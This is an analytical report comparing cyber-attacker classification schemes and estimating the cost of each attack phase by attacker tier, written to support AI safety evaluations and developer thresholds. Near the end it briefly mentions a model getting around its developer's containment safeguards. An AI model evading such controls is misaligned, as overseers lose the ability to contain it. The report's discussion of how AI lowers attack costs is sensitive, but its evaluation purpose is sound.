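A company may describe its defences using RAND's levels while a Pentagon study of the same attackers uses the Defense Science Board's tiers. The two scales can be converted only roughly because they use different criteria. The Defense Science Board sorts attackers mainly by technique, above all by how they obtain vulnerabilities, while RAND sorts them by the people, time, money and access that go into a single operation.

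| DSB tier | Nearest RAND level | Where the match is rough |
|---|---|---|
| I: uses other people's tools | OC1 | OC1 also covers experienced hackers who attack at random |
| II: builds tools for known flaws | OC2 | An OC2 operation may use a new flaw, which is a Tier III technique |
| III: uses unknown malicious code and sells stolen data | OC2 or OC3 | One gifted person can reach Tier III, but OC3 assumes ten professionals or an insider |
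| IV: works in an organised team, criminal or state | OC3 or OC4 | RAND separates most criminal teams from state teams |
| V: state that tampers with products | OC4 or OC5 | RAND doesn't require tampering at any level |
| VI: state that combines all its powers, at scale | OC4 and OC5 | Tier VI requires many operations at once, but an OC level describes one |
| No tier of its own | OC3 (insiders) | An insider may not need a vulnerability at all |

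The numbers are most misleading in the middle of the scales. A criminal gang of ten that finds its own zero-days belongs in Tier IV but only in OC3. A reader who took "Tier IV" to mean "OC4" would think the gang had state backing and ten times the people and money it has.

### Four attackers who fit badly

| Attacker | DSB tier | RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Lone hacktivist | I or II | OC1 or OC2 |
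| Ransomware affiliate | I by its own skill, up to IV by its tools | OC2 alone, OC3 with its suppliers |
| Disgruntled insider | None, or I by skill | OC3 |
| State espionage unit | IV to VI | Usually OC4, but OC2 to OC5 depending on the operation |

A hacktivist attacks computers as a form of political protest. The word describes a motive, so it doesn't determine the attacker's rank. *Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, objects to labels such as "hacktivist" and "malicious insider" because they encourage preconceptions and obscure what an attacker can do. A protester who downloads a ready-made tool is in Tier I and OC1, and one who writes tools is in Tier II and probably OC2. Either might spend a year attacking a company they hate without pay. The DSB tiers don't count time, and RAND's levels assume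 that time rises with staff and money, so a year of work normally goes with the 100 people and $10 million of OC4. A protester who works for a year on an OC1 budget therefore doesn't fit either scale well.

A ransomware affiliate rents software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and often buys access to the victim's systems from another criminal. Because the affiliate relies on others for both code and access, it looks like a Tier I attacker, although a Tier IV team may have written the software. On RAND's scale, the affiliate alone would be about OC2, while the whole operation, including the developers and their servers, is closer to OC3. The OC3 rating is probably better because RAND ranks operations, but it doesn't show how much capability the affiliate would lose if the police shut down its supplier.

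A disgruntled insider who copies files with a valid password has exploited no flaw, so the Defense Science Board (DSB) tiers are of little use for classifying the theft. The DSB does mention insiders, but as recruits whom a Tier VI state bribes or blackmails. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because of their access, alongside outside groups with far more skill.

A state hacking unit can be hard to place if the country is small. Suppose its intelligence service has fifteen hackers and a modest budget. Its size and budget fit OC3, but it has legal cover, which appears only at OC4 and OC5 in the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint. Its members can carry on after the victim identifies them, which a criminal gang often can't. However, the unit lacks the hundred specialists of an OC4 operation. It is also hard to place on the DSB scale, because the government may be able to support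 its hackers with spies, as in Tier VI, but not to run many such operations at once.

In all four cases the attacker is strong in one respect and weak in another, so a single rank must either ignore one respect or average the two.

### Scoring skill and resources separately

The alternative is to give an attacker several scores. STIX, a format for exchanging threat data, grades skill with seven values: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. According to *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication*, a section of the STIX specification, skill is separate from resources because a brilliant attacker may have very few resources, while one with minimal skill may have those of an organised crime ring. *6.2 Attack Resource Level* lists six levels of resources: individual, club, contest, team, organization and government. These levels are based on a library of attacker types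 that the chipmaker Intel published in 2007.

Seven values for skill and six for resources give 42 possible combinations, but the two scales aren't completely separate. The top skill value, "strategic", is close to the DSB's Tier V. It describes an attacker who can influence supply chains to introduce vulnerabilities, which usually takes more than skill.

STIX also handles the ransomware affiliate better than either ranked scale does. In STIX 2.1 (OASIS Open, 2025), an analyst can record that one attacker wrote a piece of malware and another uses it, and can distinguish infrastructure an attacker owns from infrastructure it merely uses. These records preserve facts a single rank loses, but they don't show how dangerous the affiliate is. Analysts designed STIX to share what they know about attackers, and an evaluator would have to add the thresholds.

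### Sandia's matrix

*Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007), from Sandia, tries to give attackers both a profile and a rank. It describes an attacker by seven attributes. Three concern commitment: intensity (what the attacker will risk), stealth and time. The other four are technical personnel, knowledge of computers, knowledge of physical systems, and access (the ability to place somebody inside a restricted system). Each attribute has three or four grades, which allows 3,888 possible profiles. The paper's matrix includes only eight of these, numbered from Level 1, the most dangerous, to Level 8.

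An attacker who matches none of the eight levels goes into the one with the most similar profile. Suppose an insider has high access but otherwise matches Level 6, which describes one or a few people with medium knowledge and low access. The only level with high access is Level 1, which also requires hundreds of technical staff, so Level 6 is still the nearest. The insider's rating therefore leaves out their high access, which is the one thing that makes them dangerous.

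Duggan and colleagues checked the matrix in two ways. Another Sandia team used the attributes to analyse possible attacks on cargo shipments and found the attributes complete and independent of one another. Duggan's team then placed a few real cases in the matrix, mostly from news reports. They assigned Level 6 to Joseph Konopka ("Dr. Chaos"), who pleaded guilty in 2002 to six felonies after a campaign of arson and sabotage against power and communications equipment. They treated the 2007 attacks on Estonian websites as the work of a high-level attacker, but only on the assumption that a single organisation was responsible, which nobody had established.

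This is fairly weak validation, because it shows that analysts can fit cases into the matrix but doesn't test whether two analysts would choose the same level. The stated rules also conflict with the table. Duggan and colleagues write that attackers with more technical staff necessarily have greater knowledge, yet Level 7 has tens of staff and low knowledge, while Level 6 has at most several people and medium knowledge. Even so, Mateski and colleagues report that by 2012 the matrix was part of the method for assessing threats to civilian agencies of the US government.

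The most important rule for AI in Sandia's scale is that the knowledge score excludes any proficiency the attacker finds or buys elsewhere. Funding and technology are "multipliers", which can make an attacker more capable but never change its level. A rented AI model would presumably count as bought-in skill, so a beginner would stay in Level 8 however good the model was. That rating could badly mislead a power company preparing for an attack, but it suits an evaluator, who needs a description of the attacker without AI to measure uplift.

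### The 2026 taxonomy for open-weight models

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* attempts to describe attackers specifically for tests of AI models. James Zhang wrote it as a master's project at Tsinghua University, mainly for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers can't withdraw a model or monitor its use after release, so they have to think about possible attackers beforehand. The taxonomy covers hacking as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

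| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S1–S5) | Writes prompts in existing services | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do | STIX's skill vocabulary |
| Prior domain knowledge (P1–P5) | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery | Theories of how people acquire skill |
| Organizational capacity (C1–C5) | Up to four people who do everything | Institution of 100 or more | Studies of terrorist groups |
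| Operational infrastructure (I1–I4) | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities | Breaks in access, control and scale |
| Financial capacity (F1–F5) | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Costs of past attacks |
| Time horizon (T1–T5) | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Terrorists' planning times and the length of network intrusions |

The S levels measure skill with AI models. Skill at hacking belongs under prior domain knowledge.

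- S1 (basic): the attacker writes prompts for a service that somebody else runs.
- S2 (intermediate): the attacker runs a model on a system it controls.
- S3 (advanced): the attacker builds software around the model, for example to give it tools, lasting memory and long tasks to carry out by itself.
- S4 (expert): the attacker changes the model's weights, for instance by training it to stop refusing requests.
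- S5 (pioneer): the attacker develops abilities that the field had not thought possible.

An excellent hacker who has only used a chatbot is therefore S1 but may be P5, while a machine-learning engineer with no knowledge of security could be S4 and P1. The distinction is useful because the two would need quite different help from a model. But the boundaries between the S levels may not last. The agent that solved RAND's hacking challenges in 2026 came with tools and could carry out long tasks by itself, so users with little more than S1 skills got much of what defines S3.

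Zhang followed a published method for building taxonomies. The researcher first chooses the general property to classify, which here was the capacities that would help somebody do harm with AI. The researcher then derives attributes from theory or data and revises them until they meet a list of conditions. Zhang took the six attributes from four earlier works, including RAND's levels and Lockheed Martin's kill chain. Zhang based the tiers for most attributes on theory, but used data for money and time.

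The data fit hacking only loosely. The main source on money is a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. For time, Zhang combined the planning periods of terrorists in the United States with figures from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders stay in a network before being detected. The median stay was 14 days in 2025. Mandiant's figures exclude preparation, so a spy who prepared for a year and was caught a week after breaking in would be counted as one week. Zhang acknowledges that the two sources measure different stages of an attack and uses them only as rough guides.

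The method has thirteen conditions for a finished taxonomy, including that it is concise and that no attribute repeats another. Zhang, who designed the taxonomy, judged that it met all of them, but the paper reports no trial in which several evaluators independently profiled the same attacker.

The paper's two worked examples suggest that such a trial might go badly. One is a criminal group of five with "intermediate" AI skills and rented infrastructure, which Zhang scores S3 and I3. The taxonomy defines intermediate skill as S2, and I3 requires infrastructure that the group owns and runs. The other example, a radicalised biologist with little experience beyond consumer AI services, gets S2 although the description fits S1. At least three of the twelve scores look wrong. If the designer can't apply the tiers consistently, other people will probably need clearer rules.

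The taxonomy also does little to distinguish among the strongest attackers. RAND's OC4 operation takes a year and its OC5 operation takes several, but both are T5. A team of 100 and a team of 1,000 are both C5. The taxonomy has no attribute for legal cover, which helped to distinguish the small state unit from a gang.

### One number or several?

A single scale is much easier to use for decisions. RAND can match each level of attacker to a level of security because its levels have an order. Separate scores for attributes such as money and skill don't provide one, so an evaluator can't rank a rich beginner against a penniless expert without first deciding how much money is worth how much skill. Zhang's six attributes allow 12,500 combinations, far more than anyone could test, so an evaluator still has to choose a few attackers to focus on.

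A single number can also be shared when the details must stay secret. Duggan and colleagues wanted intelligence agencies to be able to tell a power company that it faced, say, a Level 3 attacker without revealing who the attacker was or how the agencies knew, as a full profile might.

Separate attributes are better for measuring what AI changes. A capable agent can give a lone hacktivist hacking knowledge and do work that would otherwise need several people, but it can't provide immunity from arrest or physical access to a server room. Unlike a single rank, separate scores can show that skill and labour have improved while legal cover and physical access have stayed the same.

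Patience is harder to classify. An agent that works through the night may reduce the commitment that an attack requires, even though it doesn't make anyone more committed to a cause. A model might also help an attacker gain physical access, for example by helping to write the message that persuades an employee to open a door. So it would be a mistake to decide in advance which attributes AI can affect. Scoring the attributes separately lets an evaluator check each one.

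Profiles also lead more directly to a test than a label like "low-skilled attacker", which leaves the test conditions undecided. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends that evaluators publish the profile before the test and use it to set the conditions. For an S1 attacker, testers should only use prompts, but for S4 they should also retrain the model. If the attacker has prior knowledge, testers should provide hints for the steps it could already do alone, and if it has a large budget, they should provide a matching amount of computing power.

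Profiling attackers by their attributes works only if evaluators use the same attributes. Zhang points to the agencies that rate companies on environmental and social conduct, which each chose what to measure. The correlations between six major agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and differences in what they measured accounted for 38% of the divergence. If AI developers each invented their own attacker profile, their results could be just as hard to compare.

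An evaluator can combine the two approaches by giving each attacker a level and noting any attribute that doesn't fit it. Sandia's matrix has a profile for every level, but Sandia's mistake with the insider was to discard the attribute that didn't fit. "Level 6, but with high access" is nearly as short as "Level 6" and much more informative. An AI developer could likewise set its threshold at "OC3, insider" instead of "OC3", so that the threshold stays simple and testers know whom to imitate.

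## What does each phase of an attack cost, and how does that change by tier?

Where an attacker would get stuck depends on both its attributes and how much work each phase of the attack takes. In 2025, Google DeepMind published estimates of that work, after asking ten of Google's own security experts what it would cost to repeat thirteen well-known attacks. The estimates assume the same attacker every time, so they don't show how costs differ between tiers. Combining them with RAND's figures for staff and time gives a rough answer, at least for the lower levels.

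### A price index for attacks

Statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods. Rodriguez and colleagues propose choosing a similar basket of typical cyberattacks and estimating how much cheaper an AI model would make each one.

To fill the basket, they studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past intrusions. They settled on seven types of attack:

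- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties
- zero-day attacks
- SQL injection and cross-site scripting, which both exploit weaknesses in websites.

They favoured types of attack that are common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion makes the basket a poor sample of attacks in general, because it over-represents those that AI is likely to help with. One of the main sources also covers only known groups of persistent, mostly state-linked hackers who had used Google's Gemini models, so the basket may represent amateurs' attacks less well.

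The next stage is bottleneck analysis, which identifies the phases that slow attackers down. For phishing, the bottlenecks include gathering information about the target. For a zero-day attack, they include finding the flaw and keeping it secret until the attack. The framework concentrates its tests on these bottlenecks.

Each test should measure how much a model eases one bottleneck for attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring how long the model takes compared with a human or ordinary tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task against many targets. The evaluator then combines the results into a "cost differential score", which is higher when the model helps attackers more. For studying tiers, the expertise a user still needs is probably the most informative measure and the hardest to obtain.

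Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag tasks and recorded how often it succeeded, not how much time or money it saved. The model solved 11 tasks, a result that is now only of historical interest. They show possible savings in a heat map of phases and attack types, but give no formula for turning success rates into savings.

### Thirteen attacks at Google's rates

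The survey behind the bottlenecks is more useful today than the test results. Rodriguez and colleagues chose attacks since 2010 that had caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, serious economic damage or espionage on the scale of states:

- attacks on infrastructure: Stuxnet (2010) and the Ukrainian power grid (2015)
- destructive attacks and ransomware: WannaCry (2017), NotPetya (2017) and the Irish health service (2021)
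- state espionage: Duqu 2.0 (2015), the US Office of Personnel Management (2015), SolarWinds (2020) and the Storm-0558 intrusion at Microsoft (2023)
- data breaches: Target (2013), Anthem (2015), Equifax (2017) and Marriott (2018).

Each of the ten experts estimated the time and money needed for two attacks. Seven attacks had two estimates and six had one. For each phase, the experts read a detailed description of what the attackers had done, then estimated how many working days a security expert of median skill at Google would need to repeat it without AI, and how much that person would have to spend on things like hardware. They gave ranges and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Experts who had covered the same attack read each other's reasoning and could revise their figures. If only one expert had covered an attack, a second commented anonymously.

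Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and worked out each phase's share of the total. They call a phase a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's estimated resources.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
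| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |
| Actions on objectives, without SolarWinds | | 11.00% | $16,500 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

It isn't obvious which attacks each average covers. Rodriguez and colleagues mention averaging over the attacks in which a phase was a bottleneck, but they can't have calculated the shares that way, because a bottleneck takes at least 10% by definition and four of the seven average shares are below 10%. The seven shares also add up to about 100.5%, as expected, apart from rounding, if each covers all thirteen attacks. The numbers in the second column therefore presumably count only bottlenecks. The dollar averages could cover either set of attacks.

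Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and accounted for more than a third of the cost on average. A model that halved the work of weaponization would therefore cut these attackers' costs by about 18%, while one that did all the installation work for free would cut them by about 3%. In the four data breaches, however, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases.

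Weaponization cost 4.6 times as much as reconnaissance on average, but its average share was less than twice as large. If both dollar averages cover the same attacks, the likely reason is that a few expensive attacks needed a lot of weaponization. Those attacks greatly raise the average cost but count no more than cheap ones in the average share. A typical attack on the list was probably cheaper than the dollar figures suggest.

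SolarWinds distorts the figures for actions on objectives even more. In that attack, the intruders got into customers' systems by hiding a backdoor in updates to widely used network software. Leaving it out cuts the phase's average cost from $525,000 to $16,500 and its average share of an attack's cost from 17.60% to 11.00%. If those shares cover thirteen attacks with SolarWinds and twelve without it, the phase made up about 97% of the estimated cost of SolarWinds (13 × 17.60 − 12 × 11.00). The same arithmetic puts the phase's cost in SolarWinds at about $6.6 million, or $2.6 million if the dollar averages cover only the five attacks in which the phase was a bottleneck. Without SolarWinds, weaponization's average share would rise to about 39%.

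One case can move the averages this much because the sample is so small. The sample also consists of notorious attacks, and most attackers aim at something less ambitious. The survey doesn't include the cost of failed attempts.

### A bill for every phase

The survey adapted a method that Meland, Sindre and Haga (2020) describe in *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs*. They wanted to estimate the risk of attacks on new technology, which has few records of past incidents, so they estimated what an attacker would have to buy, learn or do in each of the seven phases.

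Each phase in the model has a list of resources, and the attacker needs all of them. A resource may be a skill, a physical object, software, data, or an action such as bribing somebody. Each resource has one or more alternatives, and the attacker needs only one of these. The analyst gives every alternative a range of costs and a confidence between 0 and 1.

The minimum cost of the attack is the sum of the cheapest alternative for each resource in every phase, and the maximum is the sum of the most expensive ones. To calculate confidence in the total, the model averages the confidence of each resource's alternatives and multiplies these averages together. With two resources in each of the seven phases and a confidence of 0.9 for each resource, the result is 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. Meland and colleagues consider it natural that confidence falls as the number of resources grows. But an analyst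 who splits one resource into two also lowers the score without knowing any less, so the score isn't much use for comparing a detailed model with a simple one.

Their main example is an attack on the electronic chart display that a ship's crew uses to navigate. An attacker can study the system by buying a unit for $10,000 to $30,000 or by running a much cheaper software simulation. Delivery is the expensive part because the display has no connection to outside networks, so the attacker has to get onto the ship's bridge or bribe an insider. Connecting the display to the internet for easier updates would remove most of that cost, so the shipping company would need other defences.

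Meland and colleagues then ask who could carry out the attack. They first tried matching its total cost to attackers' assumed wealth, but this helped little because the richest attacker is not always the most likely. Their software instead uses a library of attacker profiles and rules out those without the money, patience, technical skill, access or willingness to break the law that the attack requires. For the ship, the most probable remaining attacker was a "cyber warrior".

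Eight security professionals tried an early version of the software. Seven said the main difficulty was telling a resource from an alternative, but all eight thought the method would make people more aware of the threat. The trial tested whether people could use the software and did not check whether its costs were right.

Google's survey adopted the phases and cost ranges, but not the matching of costs to attackers, which an analyst needs to draw any conclusions about tiers.

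### One attacker throughout

Every estimate in Google's survey assumes an expert of median skill at Google, so the results show how costs vary between attacks and phases, but not between tiers. The $206,700 figure for weaponization is an estimate for that expert, not for attackers in general. An amateur might never finish the work, while someone who had spent years on the target software might finish it in a week.

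Rodriguez and colleagues asked their experts for the minimum that a sophisticated attacker might need in each phase. However, the paper gives averages only for the median expert, so readers can't use them to compare the two levels of skill.

Lack of skill matters more in some phases of an attack than in others, so multiplying every phase's cost by the same factor wouldn't give accurate estimates for less skilled attackers. A beginner might take twice as long as an expert to study a company's website and fifty times as long to write an exploit. AI doesn't necessarily remove the difference. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study by Cisco's security researchers of how attackers use AI, reports that an attacker's existing skill still has a large effect on the result.

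Hamin and Scott (2024) did vary the attacker in *Hacking with AI*, an earlier report for the American think tank the Atlantic Council. For each phase, they asked whether the AI of the time could improve sophisticated attackers, and whether it could bring in more unsophisticated ones or let them do more.

| Phase | Helps sophisticated attackers? | Helps unsophisticated attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Maybe | Yes |
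| Gaining access by social engineering | Yes | Yes |
| Gaining access by discovering vulnerabilities | No | No |
| Gaining more privileges and moving through the network | No | Maybe |
| Impact (achieving the attacker's aim) | No | Maybe |
| Evading defences | No | No |

The evidence came from a review of other people's research and a small original experiment. In June 2023, four people, three of whom had never written code, tried to solve online hacking games with either ChatGPT or Google Search. ChatGPT helped the beginners write working commands faster, but it also made mistakes that they couldn't recognise.

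The ratings are now out of date. AI models can find unknown flaws, an ability that Hamin and Scott already thought likely to improve, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI can support attackers at several steps of an attack. The table's layout remains more useful, because in three of its six rows the same model gave the two kinds of attacker different amounts of help. In reconnaissance, for example, a model that quickly summarises public information lets a criminal with little time go after more victims, while a skilled team with one target probably already has good tools for the job.

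### From dollars to days

None of these published surveys breaks costs down by both phase and tier, but Google's figures can be compared with RAND's. The calculation below is an illustration, not a finding of either organisation.

The comparison should use working days rather than dollars. With 250 working days in a year, Google's salary figure comes to $2,000 a day, so an OC2 operation's entire budget of $10,000 would pay for one week of one person's work. RAND can't have assumed such wages, since its OC4 budget comes to about $400 per person per day. Amateurs and many criminals also work for themselves, without a salary. Dividing Google's costs by $2,000 mostly recovers the working days that the experts originally estimated.

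The whole attack then takes about 164 person-days. Weaponization takes about 103 of these, reconnaissance 22, exploitation 10, command and control 9, delivery 8, actions on objectives 8 (excluding SolarWinds) and installation 4. If the dollar averages include the experts' estimates of direct expenses, the true person-day figures are somewhat lower.

RAND gives the time at the three lowest levels only as "several" days, weeks or months. Suppose these mean five working days at OC1, four weeks at OC2 and four months at OC3. A phase is limiting at a given level if attackers at that level can't complete it with their own skill, time or money.

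| Level | Person-days available | What fits | Limiting phase, judged by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: one person, five days | 5 | Installation only | Every phase except installation |
| OC2: one person, four weeks | 20 | Any one of the five shorter phases, but not all five together | Weaponization, and reconnaissance by a small margin |
| OC3: ten people, four months | 800 | The whole attack, almost five times | None for the average attack |

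Almost every phase is too long for OC1, but extra time is least likely to help with weaponization. An amateur can shorten reconnaissance by choosing an easier target or learning less about it, but one who doesn't know how to write an exploit may still fail with a hundred days instead of five.

At OC2, weaponization takes five times as long as the attacker has. This result doesn't depend much on which attacks the dollar averages cover. If weaponization's average covers only the nine attacks in which it was a bottleneck, the average over all thirteen could be as low as 72 days, which is still far too long. Reconnaissance could fall to about 12 days, which would fit within the attacker's available time.

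An OC3 team can comfortably carry out the average attack if its members can divide the work. If only one of them can write the exploit, the 103 days of work would take about five months, which is close to the limit. An attack like SolarWinds would be too much for the team even if the work were divided. Its actions on objectives alone would take between 1,300 and 3,300 person-days, depending on how one reads the averages, and OC3 has about 800.

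RAND's experts put the largest change in a similar place. Their score for finding and using a zero-day rises most between OC2 and OC3. This agreement is only slightly reassuring, because weaponization covers more than zero-days and Google's sample contains only extreme cases.

The same reduction in work from AI can have different effects at different tiers. Suppose a model halves the work in every phase, so that the attack takes 82 person-days instead of 164. The OC1 and OC2 attackers still can't carry it out. The OC3 team, which could already do it, can now do it almost ten times in four months instead of almost five, which is throughput uplift. The total work would have to fall by about 88% before the OC2 attacker could carry out the attack, and by about 97% for the OC1 attacker. At least for attacks this demanding, small reductions therefore help the stronger attacker first, and only very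 large ones enable weaker attackers to carry them out.

A phase can also be limiting without being a bottleneck in Google's sense. Getting onto a ship's bridge may take one day of work, but a gang on another continent can't do it. An evaluator who looked only for phases that take a lot of work would miss this kind of obstacle.

Adding up the phases also wrongly assumes that each one succeeds. The chance of completing the attack is the product of each phase's chance of success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the overall chance for one type of attack in two ways. Multiplying the estimates for each phase gives 0.084, while the results of AISI's simulated company network, at the level of Mythos Preview, give 0.60. The paper uses the higher figure and treats the sevenfold gap as an open question.

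Fairly small errors could produce such a gap. In an attack with seven equally difficult phases, a 70% chance of success in each gives about an 8% chance overall, and a 93% chance gives about 60%. Multiplying the chances also treats the phases as independent, which they may not fully be, because an agent that is good enough for one is likely to be good at the next. Judging an attacker phase by phase can therefore make a whole attack look harder than it is.

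### Reused tools

Google's experts estimated the cost of repeating each attack, but a state's hackers rarely start from scratch. In RAND's example, someone judges an attack by the $500,000 it might cost to buy or develop an exploit for the Chrome browser. For a state that already has such an exploit, the marginal cost of another operation is far below the total cost, which includes developing the tools.

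An exploit can stay useful for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND estimate that an average of 6.9 years pass between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and someone else publicly disclosing it. If a state spread the $206,700 cost of weaponization over five operations, that cost would be about $41,000 per operation, less than the $44,800 for reconnaissance. Over twenty operations, it would be about $10,000 per operation.

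Reconnaissance is harder to reuse because each target is different. A state with a good stock of tools may therefore spend the most on reconnaissance and on what it does after breaking in when it runs its next operation. A model that studies targets or sorts through stolen files might save such a state more than one that writes exploits, although the survey's averages suggest the opposite.

Reuse also carries risks. In Lockheed Martin's case, an old backdoor exposed the attacker's new exploit. A state may also keep its best tools for its most important targets. Its marginal cost is then low for routine operations, but much closer to the full cost for the few that need something new.

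### Bought phases

Criminals who lack the skill to complete a phase of an attack can pay somebody else to do it, so the phase limits them only if they can't afford the service. Meland and colleagues include hiring a criminal service in their model as another option with a price.

How much this helps depends on what the attacker needs to buy. A single zero-day sells for $10,000 to $2.5 million, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The cheapest would use up an OC2 operation's whole budget, and the most expensive would exceed an OC3 operation's. An OC1 attacker with $1,000 could buy only ready-made tools for known flaws, which might work against a careless victim but would not be enough to repeat an attack like Stuxnet.

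If the OC2 attacker in the illustration buys only weaponization, the other six phases still take 61 person-days, and the attacker has 20. If the attacker also buys access to a victim's network from another criminal, that purchase covers reconnaissance, delivery, exploitation and installation. The two remaining phases, command and control and actions on objectives, take about 17 days together, so the attack becomes possible for someone who could not have completed most of it alone. Ransomware affiliates work in roughly this way.

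For an attacker who can rent tools, a model that writes exploits may be worth no more than the price of the service it replaces. If a criminal can rent a working tool for $500, a model that produces an equally good one saves $500, even if an expert would have needed a hundred days to build it from scratch. The model would be worth more if it made tools that nobody sells, or if the police had closed the market.

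Somebody also has to find the suppliers, judge the goods and make the parts work together. None of the seven phases includes this work, so the survey's costs leave it out. Anthropic's finding about orchestration suggests that it may be becoming more important.

### The cost of staying hidden

An attacker who breaks in and is thrown out the next morning has completed most of the phases and may have gained nothing. The work of staying hidden is spread across other phases. The attacker makes malware that security software doesn't recognise during weaponization, then makes the backdoor and its messages look like normal activity during installation and command and control.

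Estimates of the cost of repeating an attack can miss some of this. Google's experts knew which methods had worked, so they didn't have to allow for abandoned plans or weeks of waiting until it was safe to act. The attacker they imagined was also a Google employee, who presumably wouldn't need to hide from the police. Rodriguez and colleagues themselves found that existing tests of AI often overlook evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system).

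The missing cost could be large for spies. RAND reports that most advanced, persistent attackers stay in place for years before being discovered. If one operator spends two days a week maintaining a backdoor for two years, that adds about 200 person-days, more than the entire average attack in the illustration. An OC3 team that planned to finish in four months couldn't maintain a backdoor for that long, however quickly it broke in.

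The need for stealth also limits how much an attacker can save by choosing the cheapest method. Meland and colleagues calculate a highest cost as well as a lowest because cheap alternatives may be easier to detect. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can plan around the lowest cost, but one who needs to stay for years will often have to pay closer to the highest.

### Espionage, ransomware and protest

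Attackers of similar skill can therefore need very different amounts of work and money for each phase, depending on what they want. An espionage team can reuse its tools, but it has to study each target, remain hidden and search what it steals, so much of its work may come at the beginning and the end. A ransomware gang can buy many of the early phases and needs to stay hidden only until it locks the files, after which it has to negotiate a payment and launder the money. Hacktivists who want publicity may not need to break in at all. For a denial-of-service attack, Rodriguez and colleagues list as bottlenecks generating enough traffic, getting past the target's filters, keeping the attack going and remaining anonymous. These bottlenecks fit the seven phases badly. Meland and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a different set of phases for denial of service. None of Google's thirteen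 cases was a hacktivist attack. Spies and criminals use AI for some of the same jobs. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes Russian and Chinese espionage groups using it for reconnaissance and phishing, and members of the Black Basta ransomware gang discussing ChatGPT as a way to write phishing messages. Saving an hour on a phishing email could make less difference to the spies, who might still have two years of work ahead of them.

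## Which attackers do current AI assessments and safety thresholds name?

Most of the largest AI developers have published safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. A threshold is the level of ability at which the company has promised to act. Most published cyber thresholds don't specify who is using the model, so they don't relate to an attacker's tier.

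The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds are based on the computing power used in training, capability thresholds on what the model can do, outcome thresholds on harmful events the model could help bring about, and risk thresholds on the likelihood or severity of harm. Computing power is the easiest to measure but a poor guide to danger, while risk is the most relevant but very hard to estimate. Most companies have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise. These can leave out the attacker, because a tester can check whether a model writes exploits without considering who would use them. Estimating how likely an attack is, however, requires deciding who might attempt it.

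### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, with suitable tools, it can write working zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

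Neither threshold specifies who is using the model. The same document does specify a user for biological and chemical weapons, where a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a "novice", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The baseline for that comparison is a novice with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

OpenAI's reasons suggest why it treats hacking differently. It set the High threshold because automation could greatly increase the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. This throughput uplift could help anyone who already attacks networks. High also covers the danger that a model might get around OpenAI's safeguards for containing it, in which case there may be no human attacker. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI worries that someone acting alone could cause a catastrophe by hacking military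 or industrial systems.

The cyber thresholds have no baseline of their own. OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if the outcome could not be achieved with existing tools (2021 is again the example) at that scale, for that cost or by that threat actor. This rule takes the attacker into account, but OpenAI uses it to choose which risks to track, before it rates any model.

A model that reaches High needs strong security and safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside OpenAI. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

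A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also names an attacker. It explains how the company complies with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) published it in May 2026 and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The newer document's three cyber tiers rank models rather than attackers, so its Tier 3 is unrelated to the Defense Science Board's Tier III. Tier 2 repeats most of the Preparedness Framework's wording for High but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical.

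OpenAI doesn't define "small organisation". RAND's ten-person criminal team at OC3 would presumably count, but three amateurs might too. "Capability uplift" is an odd name for removing bottlenecks to scaling, because removing them mostly lets attackers do more of what they already do.

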